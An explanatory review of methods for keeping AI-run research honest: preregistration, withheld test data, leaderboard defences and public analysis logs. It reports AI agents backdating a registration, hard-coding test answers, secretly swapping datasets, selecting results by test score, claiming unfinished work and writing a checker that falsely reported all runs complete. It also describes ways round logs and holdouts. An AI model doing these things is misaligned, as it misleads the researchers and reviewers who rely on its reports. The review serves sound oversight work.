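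The 53% threshold for the diaries is low, because a fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of trials. A conventional significance test would have required 59. Of the 184 usable diary results, 24% crossed the threshold, and hacks carried over to the next model 27% of the time. A hacked prompt was therefore hardly more likely to give a false effect on the next model than any prompt was on any model. The protocol should achieve roughly this, since it replaces the best of many attempts with a single new one, but it does not make that single attempt more reliable. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one combination that produced a false effect, so a researcher who waited for a newer model and searched again would often have found one.

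Researchers lose little by waiting for the next eligible model release. The median delay was about ten days, and when Thomas and colleagues built real effects into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat run of the same model did. They suggest building the protocol into autonomous research systems, but it helps only where a language model's outputs are the data. If an agent is running regressions on an existing survey, a newer model will analyze the same survey responses.

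### A public register of AI hypotheses

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose requiring preregistration for automated research in the natural sciences. An AI system would have to file each hypothesis in a central, public, machine-readable repository before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. Human researchers have often resisted preregistration because of the extra work, but an automated system can register a hypothesis with one API call. Bisht and colleagues therefore argue that skipping this step could only be deliberate.

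Their other reason is that journals publish few failures, so models trained on published papers learn little about what does not work. A register of hypotheses, including those that failed, could supply that missing training data and steer later systems away from ideas that many others have already tried. Bisht and colleagues admit that it would be hard to get everyone to agree on one repository and use it.

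Registering a hypothesis also commits an agent to less than registering an analysis does. An agent that has filed only a hypothesis can still look at the data and then choose among the many statistical tests that could count as support for it. To control the error rate, entries in a register would need something like CONFIRM's detailed plans. The register would also need rules against filing many plans and reporting only one.

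### Plans written after the results

An agent that can run an analysis in minutes can run it before writing the plan. Suppose it tries 20 tests on data with no real effects and one comes out significant. It then registers a plan for that test alone and reruns it on the same data. The registration is genuine and the article matches the plan exactly, but the p-value is meaningless because the agent chose the test after seeing its result.

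Late registration has already happened in AI-run research. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a series of studies on how well AI models find faults in other models' work. Claude, Anthropic's model, designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. Claude registered every study that involved model calls, with two exceptions that Dong names. The plans constrained the conclusions, since five hypotheses failed by rules fixed in advance.

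One exception was an analysis of whether the faults that the AI auditors missed were more often ones where the code's instructions had left the right answer unclear. The agent computed the comparison and saved it in the project's repository. It registered the analysis a day later, wrongly stating in the document that the registration had come first. The document has since been withdrawn, and Dong treats the analysis as unregistered. An earlier amendment had fixed the basic method, but not three of the further comparisons. In two other studies, the agent recorded a change to the plan too late. In one, it recorded the change at the same time as the new test items the change governed, and in the other, it did so after two pilot readings the change covered.

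These lapses are visible because Dong disclosed them and the repository kept dated copies of both plans and results. Neither is guaranteed in other studies. A hash kept by the agent would not have helped, because it can show that a file has not changed but not when it was written. Dates in the agent's own files are also weak evidence, because whoever controls the computer can usually alter them. If the agent decides when to call the register, there is also little reassurance in Bisht and colleagues' confidence that evasion would have to be deliberate.

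Defenders of preregistration have a two-part answer. The first part is to have an independent registry time-stamp the plan when it receives it. The agent then cannot backdate the plan, and a false date in the document is easy to expose. The time stamp shows that the plan existed by a certain time, but it cannot rule out that the agent had already run the analysis in private, as in the example of the 20 tests.

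The second part is to release the data only after registration. For large datasets, Nosek and colleagues suggest that researchers explore one part of the data, register the predictions that emerge, and only then open the holdout. Similarly, an economist can register a forecast of official statistics before anyone has seen them, and Thomas and colleagues registered their plan for a model before it came out. In an AI-run study, whoever holds the data could wait for the registry's receipt before giving the agent access, so that no one has to rely on the agent's account of which came first.

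Knowledge of related results can still influence the analysis plan. Nosek and colleagues describe a political scientist who plans to test whether religious people volunteer more, using a survey in which she has already seen that political ideology is correlated with charitable giving. She has never looked at her two variables, but they are probably correlated with the two she knows, so she is only partly blind to the result. A language model may have read hundreds of papers about a well-known public dataset during training, and it cannot list what it absorbed from them. For such data, a registration made before the agent opens the file offers less protection than one made before anyone has collected the data.

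## The case for withholding the data that decide

Unlike preregistration, which restricts what an analyst may do, withholding data restricts what the analyst can know. A fixed test on unseen data keeps its 5% false-positive rate however long the agent searched beforehand, so nobody has to foresee the agent's choices or trust its account of them. The agent can also follow up surprising results, which a fixed plan would rule out.

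This works only if nothing about the deciding data reaches the agent before it commits to a claim. (Physicists often hide the result instead and leave the data in view, and geneticists test a finding in a separate group of people.)

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, give an example of what agents do with test data they can see. They asked Claude Code and Codex to write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran a person has recited, using 258 error-prone speech transcripts. Each agent had up to an hour or 30 experiments, and kept any change that lowered its error score on those same transcripts. Over three runs each, Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But Codex achieved this largely by writing the answers to particular transcripts into its program. Its final versions contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers,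 while Claude Code's contained none.

The researchers then added a hidden test set, told the agents about it, removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorizing stopped, but because they made all four changes at once, it is unclear how much the hidden test set contributed. Codex's general method did better on the hidden test, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121, which the inflated scores could not have shown. The isolation also mattered, because some agents had read other runs' work through a shared version history or left notes for future runs. A holdout in another folder on the same computer is therefore poor protection.

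### Who holds the data

Data escrow is the simplest arrangement with an outside holder. A third party holds part of the data, ideally from the time of collection, and does nothing with it until the analyst deposits a final claim. The holder can then release the data, run the analyst's code on it, or score predictions that the analyst sends in. Once released, the data cannot serve as a withheld test again. Running the code keeps the data secret, but the holder must check that the output does not reveal individual records.

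Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, describe how biomedical prediction contests usually split their data. Participants get both the inputs and the outcomes for a training set, but only the inputs for two other sets. They can submit predictions for one of these repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their scores on the other set decide the winner. Organisers often limit the number of submissions, and round the leaderboard scores so that participants learn less from each one.

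Medicine has standing collections of this kind. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, which the US National Institutes of Health funds, publishes most of the scans it receives and sequesters about a fifth for testing finished algorithms. It uses stratified random sampling to give the two parts a similar mix of patients. In its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies that reuse test data to put a firewall between the developers and the staff who run the assessment, so that developers see only summary results. It also suggests drawing test cases at random from a larger pool, limiting how often each case is used, and logging everyone who has had access.

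These arrangements assume that the holder does not care who does well. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong otherwise. The research organisation Epoch AI kept the problems unpublished so that AI developers could not train on them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. By January 2025 it was widely known that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of the questions and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not been told this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and admitted that it should have been more open. It also prepared a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

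No public evidence showed that OpenAI had trained on FrontierMath, but outsiders couldn't check. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by using it to choose between versions of a model. In an AI-run study, the person who launches the agent often owns the data too. Hiding the holdout from the agent does little good if that person sees the result, dislikes it and runs the agent again.

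### A search with a locked evaluator

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) combines a final holdout with tight control of the search. Its protocol adapts a loop published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and needs only four files. The first is a plain-language contract that states the goal, the permitted changes and the number of attempts. The second is an evaluator, which runs the analysis on the search data and returns a single score. The agent may not alter it. The third is the analysis script, the only file the agent can edit. The fourth is a log of every attempt, including failures.

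The agent changes the script, runs the evaluator and logs the score before deciding whether to keep the change, so an interruption cannot erase the record of a failed attempt. It keeps the change if the score improved and otherwise goes back to the previous best version. When the attempts run out, the researcher tests the best script on data that the agent never had.

Shin tried this on forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The benchmark was the simple average of the forecasts in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. An earlier method by Diebold and Shin, peLASSO, drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality. It has two settings, and nobody had found a good rule for choosing them without knowing the future. Under the contract, Claude Code, with Opus 4.6, had to find one. The evaluator scored each forecast using only earlier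 data, over a period ending in 2016. Shin assembled the holdout, the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, after the search ended, so the agent's workspace contained no copy.

Each of the three independent runs had 201 to 232 attempts. The table gives the typical size of the forecast errors (the root mean squared error) as a fraction of the simple average's.

| | Search sample | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
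|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three runs beat the forecasters' average in the search sample, but their results were worse on the holdout. Run 3 had the second-best search score but did worse than the average on the holdout. Run 2 cut the error by half in the search sample and by only about a fifth on the holdout.

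The contract required the agent to concentrate on the two settings and not to bring in other methods, but according to the log, Runs 1 and 2 drifted into inventing new ones. Run 2 ranked the forecasters and corrected for their most recent error. Without that correction, Run 2's relative error on the holdout rises from 0.811 to 0.990. Run 3 followed its instructions most closely and did worst, so straying from the contract does not explain why a result failed.

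Thirty-six quarters is a small sample. One-sided tests of whether each run beat the average on the holdout gave p-values of 0.18, 0.13 and 0.85, and Shin treats them as descriptive. The holdout results are decent evidence that the search scores were too good, but weaker evidence that the methods from Runs 1 and 2 beat the average. Recommending Run 2 because it did best on the holdout also uses the holdout to choose between three methods, so its 0.811 probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

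### How a holdout wears out

Choosing between three methods on the same test data biases the result only a little, but the bias grows as more methods are compared. Suppose that 1,000 people guess the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. Each person's expected score is 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points. The best of the 1,000 scores is typically a little over three standard deviations above the mean, at about 55%. A single guesser has less than one chance in a thousand of scoring that well, so the winner looks impressive, but the winner's expected score on new questions is still 50%.

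Selecting the best of many random guesses inflates a holdout score slowly, and the best of a million guessers would score only about 58%. An analyst who builds on earlier scores can inflate the result far more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that anyone can run on a leaderboard. The attacker submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and submits their majority vote. The kept sets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 random submissions and 1,000 questions, the vote should score about 71% on those questions but only 50% on new ones.

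Ordinary analysis can overfit a holdout set by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records and 10,000 variables, none of them related to the outcome. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the outcome had the same sign in both sets, which seemed a sensible check, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the same holdout, but its true accuracy was 50%.

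An agent can run loops like this all day, and it doesn't need to see a single holdout record. The scores are enough.

### Rationing the answers

The holder of the test data can keep them reliable for longer by revealing less about them. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout, in which the analyst has the training data and may ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct predictions.

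1. It computes the average on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the training average. The analyst could already compute that number and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, the analyst has overfitted. The procedure returns the holdout average with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
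4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so that an analyst cannot find the holdout average by asking many nearly identical questions. The proof draws on differential privacy, a body of methods for publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any one person. If an answer barely depends on any single record, an analyst cannot use it to fit the quirks of particular records. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When the researchers made 20 of the variables truly predictive, the analyst still found a good classifier.

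The proof is hard to use in practice. To keep 1,000 answers within five percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of one detected case of overfitting, its formula requires about 7 million holdout records. The simulation used looser settings than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use. The theorem is more useful as a guide to how the required number of records grows. That number increases only with the logarithm of the number of questions, while every detected case of overfitting uses up budget.

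Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits a contest, where people mainly want to know who is ahead. The holder keeps a record of the participant's best score. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the holder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the holder repeats the old one. An attacker who submits random answers therefore learns almost nothing from most of them. A score can also improve by a full margin only a limited number of times, so few different histories of the contest are possible. A final model that depends on the hidden data only through such a history cannot be closely tailored to that data. A practical version automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

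The table compares the error in the reported score after k queries to a holdout of n records, leaving out constants.

| How the holder answers | How the error grows |
|---|---|
| Gives every score almost exactly | √(k/n) under the majority-vote attack |
| Thresholdout with budget B | about √(√B · log k / n) |
| Ladder | at most (log k / n)^(1/3) |
| Any method, at best | √(log k / n) |

Going from 100 queries to 10,000 multiplies the first error by ten but the Ladder's limit by only about 1.26. Both procedures work by withholding full answers to most queries. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by Dwork's group, considers a data holder who answers every query with added noise. The amount of data needed then grows with the square root of the number of queries, which is close to the best that any computationally efficient method can do.

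Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that the Ladder also fails on small samples when submissions are unlimited, a weakness that matters for agents. Their attacker tries variables one at a time, notes which one last improved the published score, keeps it and starts again. They simulated 120 records, split three ways, in which no variable predicted the outcome. After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, but the true error was close to 1. They suggest blurring the published score by averaging it over random resamples of the data.

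Participants can also get around the Ladder by using separate accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. One person can easily run a hundred copies of an agent, so a data holder should apply the limit to the person or the project rather than to each copy.

The most restrictive version returns a single bit, which indicates whether a submission beat the previous best. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with Claude-based research agents on eight machine-learning tasks. The agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores. The guarantee is also usable at realistic sizes. With 5,000 hidden records, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the reported accuracy is within 4.7 percentage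 points of the true accuracy at every improvement, with 95% confidence.

### How much wear happens in practice

For years, evidence from practice was much more reassuring than the theory. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 contests on Kaggle, the largest platform for prediction contests. Kaggle scores every submission on a public and a private part of the test set and reveals the private scores only at the end. If contestants had overfitted the public part, their private scores would have been clearly worse than their public ones.

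Public and private scores mostly agreed. In the four largest contests scored by accuracy, one of which had 35,000 submissions, they were nearly equal. Even among the top tenth of entries, the gap was at most about one percentage point. Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had larger gaps, and all five had either very small test sets or public and private parts that contained different kinds of data. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, and questioned whether limits on reuse make machine learning more reliable.

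In some contests, however, the public and private scores diverged. In a 2014 contest to detect the Higgs boson in simulated collisions, the team that led the public leaderboard fell to eighth on the private data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had said it was adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other contests where the two scores diverged, though these were chosen for having the largest gaps.

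Blum and Hardt suggest that the record may be good because contestants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one unknowingly apply the Ladder to themselves. Bertran and colleagues also suggest an explanation, that successful models tend to follow short recipes. They had one agent describe another's best model in 32 tokens (roughly words). A third agent, which saw no validation data, could largely match the model's performance from that description.

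Neither explanation holds for a searcher that is trying to exploit the score. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score whatever it took, 38 of 102 saved models scored over 10% better on that data than on a hidden holdout. Relying on validation scores can also hurt agents' results in ordinary use. *AIRA_2* (2026) discusses MLE-bench, which tests agents on Kaggle-style contests. The agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen their final entry by its hidden test score instead of their own validation score. *AIRA_2* attributes this difference to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to the use of one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the winner. Some of the difference is probably luck, since choosing by test score favours entries that happened to do well on the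 test.

The Kaggle record is also a poor guide to scientific studies. Its large contests had tens of thousands of test examples and real patterns to find, and a one-point error rarely changed which models looked good. A study may have a few hundred participants and no real effect, and a small error can move p across the 0.05 threshold.

Mahato and Dhungana (2026) simulated data reuse in *ProxyGuard*. Researchers who can't share a confidential dataset may release a synthetic substitute, and they often produce many and keep the one that looks best. The simulation had 20 substitutes, none of which met the stated requirements. In each of 5,000 trials, a researcher picked the substitute with the smallest p-value on the real target data and tried to validate it.

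| How the researcher tested the substitute | False validations |
|---|---|
| Picked the best of 20, tested it on the same data | 43.5% |
| Picked the best of 20, tested it once on sealed data | 3.1% |
| Tested all 20 on the same data with a correction for 20 tests | 2.4% |

Sealing the test data cut the error rate by more than 90%. Correcting for the number of candidates did equally well without extra data, but only because the researcher knew there were exactly 20. An agent's search rarely gives an exact count.

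A sealed test protects one claim at a time. If many agents test claims on the same sealed data, whoever holds the data has to correct for the number of claims. Claims are easier to count than analyses because each one has to go through the holder.

### What a clean holdout can miss

Many datasets are too small to divide. The leaderboard for the ARC Prize, a contest in solving visual puzzles, used a private set of 100 tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on this set and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even a fresh set of 100 tasks gives an imprecise score, with a standard error of five percentage points for a system that can solve half of all such tasks. Few clinical or social studies could set aside the 10,000 records that Roelofs and colleagues recommend. A trial with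 80 patients should usually fix its plan in advance and use every patient's data.

A language model's training data may also include information about the holdout, which Shin lists as a limitation. The agent had no file covering 2017 to 2025, but a model released in 2026 was very likely trained on text about the euro area's economic collapse in 2020 and its recovery, and could have favoured methods that suit those years. Leaving out 2020 did not change the ranking of the three runs, which is only mildly reassuring. An agent with internet access could download the figures, so Shin recommends cutting off access during the search. The safest holdout is data collected after the model was trained, but once published, it is no longer safe for testing later models.

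Finally, a random split copies any bias in the data into both parts. In the brain-scan benchmark described earlier, patients and healthy volunteers had often been scanned at different sites. If a researcher splits such data at random, the difference between scanners appears in both halves. An agent that mistakes it for a sign of disease will see its finding confirmed, with a small p-value, on data it has not seen before. A random split would also preserve the bias in a survey that missed poorer households, or in data on a treatment that doctors gave mainly to healthier patients.

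A holdout from another hospital, country or period can expose such a bias, provided the new source does not share it. But if the claim fails there, it is harder to tell why, because the agent may have fitted noise or may have found something true only in the original source. The contest with the largest gap between public and private scores in Roelofs and colleagues' study had this problem. Its public and private test data differed in kind, so one cannot tell from the drop in scores whether anyone had overfitted.

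## The case for recording every analysis

An AI agent that keeps a record of every analysis, with its code and result, can still look at all the data, follow up surprises and change its plan any number of times. Readers can then tell whether a reported effect was the only one the agent tested or the best of forty. They can also spot errors that would recur in a random holdout, such as ignoring which scanner produced each brain scan. Recording therefore suits datasets that are too small to split and exploratory work that can't be planned in advance.

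The protection is indirect, though. A record does not prevent a false finding. It gives other people a chance to notice one, if the record is complete and somebody reads it. (Whether statisticians can also use the count of attempts to correct a p-value is a separate question.)

In Shin's forecasting experiment the agent kept the log itself. It is safer for the platform that holds the data to write the log.

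### A public log of research on patient records

OpenSAFELY, a platform built at the University of Oxford, works this way. It lets researchers analyse family doctors' records for the whole population, along with hospital and death records, without receiving copies of them. It is a trusted research environment, a secure system where analysts send in code and only checked results leave.

One study on the OpenSAFELY platform, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, examines how effective and safe COVID-19 treatments are for patients in hospital. Like all users, its researchers have to write their code on randomly generated dummy data, which lets them find bugs without seeing real patient data or results. They then have to publish the code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, before the platform will run it. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group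 behind OpenSAFELY, the platform runs the code for the researchers inside the secure environment and automatically records what each action does, who requested it and when.

Anyone can look up the record of a study's analyses in OpenSAFELY's *Logs*. One study's workspace, named after the drugs tocilizumab and sarilumab, lists request 25608 on 25 January 2026 and request 25627 five days later. Each request contained one job, and both jobs succeeded. The researchers view the tables and graphs from these jobs inside the secure environment, through a tool called Airlock. Nothing leaves that environment if there is even a small risk that it would identify a person. If the team changed its analysis between the two dates, the change is in the public code.

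In February 2025 the platform supported 181 projects from 30 organisations and had delivered over a hundred completed outputs, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025). It accepted only COVID-19 questions until February 2026, when it opened to other health research. By 16 June 2026 its request numbers had reached 26,302. If requests are numbered consecutively, researchers had made 675 since the end of January, or about five a day.

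The log includes failed runs and projects that have not published anything, so it also helps with the file drawer problem. But it is not a full audit trail, because unpublished results stay inside the secure environment. OpenSAFELY's public site links to all the code ever run and to all published outputs, so an outsider can find the code for an analysis that the article leaves out, but cannot see what that analysis found.

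Counting log entries doesn't show how many analyses a team tried either, so someone has to read the code. In September 2025, OpenSAFELY's *Event log* showed a single request from the University of Bristol with 896 jobs. Some jobs only prepare data or draw charts, and one job can contain dozens of regressions.

Evidence that outsiders check the public logs is hard to find. The closest example among the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY blog posts* is a project by a summer intern, who reviewed 301 code files from 65 repositories to see which features of the platform's query language researchers used. The intern worked at the host institute, read code rather than logs, and was looking for ways to improve the tool, not for selective reporting. A public log may still discourage people from reporting results selectively, because a critic could check later, but nobody seems to have measured this.

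OpenSAFELY's record also comes from human researchers, who can wait for a job to finish and then inspect the output in Airlock. An AI agent that revises its code after every result would probably have to run inside the secure environment.

A log's starting point matters as much as whether the log is public. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes MoltJournal, a server where AI agents publish and review papers. MoltJournal records every submission, review and decision in an event log that anyone can download. The log starts when an agent submits a paper, so it misses any analysis the agent dropped beforehand, whereas OpenSAFELY's log starts when code first runs on real data.

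### What logs and code add to the paper

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how much an auditor gains from such a record. The researchers studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that produce entire machine-learning papers. Existing tasks might have appeared in either system's training data, so the researchers invented a new one. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

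Because they controlled the rule and the data, Luo and colleagues knew roughly how accurate an honest result could be. In one experiment they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no sound method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth because it had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller or synthetic one. Its papers did not always disclose the replacement.

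Other choices looked careless rather than self-serving. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four datasets out of 20, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time. When it could choose between two equally valid measures of accuracy, their order in the prompt affected its choice, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that it favoured the more flattering one. The AI Scientist v2, however, favoured easy datasets when it could see earlier systems' scores on them, drawing 47% of its choices from the easiest group, compared with 18% when the scores were hidden.

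The clearest evidence of selection came from how the systems chose which experiment to report. Both systems generate several candidate experiments and use an internal scoring step to pick one. From each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score. Because they changed nothing else, a system that ignored the test data would have made the same choices as before.

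| Candidate the system picked (200 trials each) | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the test scores reversed the candidates' ranking, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate about half the time. Someone who read only the finished paper would see one experiment with a good test score and no mention of the other four. Developers could prevent this kind of selection by hiding test scores from the scoring step. Where they haven't, readers can use the log to see which candidates the system rejected.

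Luo and colleagues then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an auditor. They assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, and half of the projects in each set had the fault. The model judged each project from the paper alone, and then from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
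| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when given only the paper. The logs and code helped with every fault, but the auditor received them together, so their separate effects are unknown. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both for AI-generated papers.

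An accuracy of 74% is still too low for a final verdict. With the full record, the auditor caught 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. Suppose 10 of 100 submissions had a fault. The auditor would flag about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so most of the projects it flagged would be sound. A newer model would probably do better, but the test may have been easier than real auditing. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand and edited the logs to match, which meant the evidence was always there to find.

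A much larger experiment in November 2026 also found that reviewers do better when they have the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the study, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 papers over twelve weeks and reviewed each other's work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees saw only the text. These referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the corrected papers acknowledged the weakness.

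During a pause in refereeing, the journal's agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that checked answers was looking them up in the answer key. The referees had reviewed only the text of papers, and nobody could tell which of their criticisms were real problems until a guest editor later turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

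### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

The agents in that study also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that a system can record the origin of its numbers at very large scale.

A ledger of reported numbers is less useful for detecting selective reporting, because it leaves out the numbers nobody reported. To find those, a reader would have to search the study's public archive of code, data and chat logs. Conclusions can also be wrong even when the numbers are correct. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect.

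Agents did far worse on *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, contributed 15 unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents each pursued all 15 ideas, producing 135 papers. The agents' instructions stated every requirement, including that each number in the paper had to trace to a log entry.

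A language-model judge with access to the papers, code and logs found that 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check. The paper did not match the code in 90 cases, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 papers included claims of work the agent had not completed. The judge also found 23 papers whose agents had used held-out data during development. Six of the nine agents failed on every paper, while the best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed on 11 of 15.

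The check was strict, since a single failed item failed the whole paper, and the judge was OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the figure of 114 failures depends on the judge. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so favouritism towards its own company's models probably doesn't explain the ranking.

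Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand, comparing them with the agents' files to find out what was wrong with the unsupported numbers. Of 53 results without proper support, 47 appeared somewhere in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One agent, for example, reported a standard deviation as if it were the error, and another gave the result of one run as the average of three. After weighting the sample to represent all the claims in those papers, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were of this kind.

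Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misattribute real numbers rather than invent them, but their own data are a reason for caution. When they changed the last digits of reported values to create numbers that were certainly wrong, 88% of the changed values still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would usually match something too, so a labeller could easily count it as misattributed.

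Checking only whether a number appears in the logs is therefore nearly useless. In this sample, such a check accepted 87–95% of the unsupported claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better one, which compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the result files. It certified 85 claims, and human labellers agreed with 78 of them. But it could certify only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were in fact traceable, so a claim's lack of certification is not evidence of misconduct.

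### Gaps in the record

An incomplete log can be worse than none if readers take it to be complete, and agents do not keep records reliably. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the required files or records, such as a plan dated before the evaluation or a list of everything the agent had attempted.

One agent, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four types of model at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but based it on the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never taken place.

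The remedy is to have software outside the agent's control write the log, and to check the log against the original plan. OpenSAFELY already keeps such an outside log. An outside log would also show any runs that the user discarded.

People can also edit a log after the fact. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, describe a system meant to expose such edits. It stores a cryptographic hash of every file, lets users add entries but not rewrite them, and logs each attempt that fails a check. In one early version, nothing verified the newest entry in the chain, so someone could alter a byte of it and both audits would still pass. Zhou and Yu added a checkpoint at the end of the chain and a test that deliberately tampers with that byte. In their main case, a preregistered test failed and the work stopped under the project's own rules, so the system can at least record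 an unwelcome result. They had no comparison group and do not claim that the system improves research.

Runs made outside the monitored system are harder to deal with. Zhou and Yu acknowledge that their system does not record anything a researcher pastes directly into an outside model. If a dataset is public, an agent could run 200 analyses on an unmonitored computer and then repeat the best one on the monitored system. The log would be accurate and tamper-proof, but it would be misleading because it would show only the repeated analysis.

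Restricting access to the data solves most of this problem. Researchers cannot download OpenSAFELY's patient records, so they have to analyze them on the platform, which logs every analysis. A data holder could do the same for an AI-run study by letting the agent work on the data only inside a monitored environment. No comparable safeguard exists for data that are already public. Even with restricted data, a researcher could study the same question in two separate databases and publish only the more welcome answer, unless someone compares the two logs.

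### Records that are too long or too revealing

A log of several hundred analyses can be too long for anyone to read, and software can also fail on large records. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker on the 135 submissions, 15 exceeded the time limit because their result files were so large, and another 16 did not fit in the available storage.

One option is to organise the record around a study's claims. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that the thing to audit is often the connection between a claim and its evidence, rather than a run or a prompt. A reader could then go straight from a sentence in the study's write-up to the runs behind it. To expose selective reporting, the record would also have to link each claim to the runs that tested the same thing and got different results.

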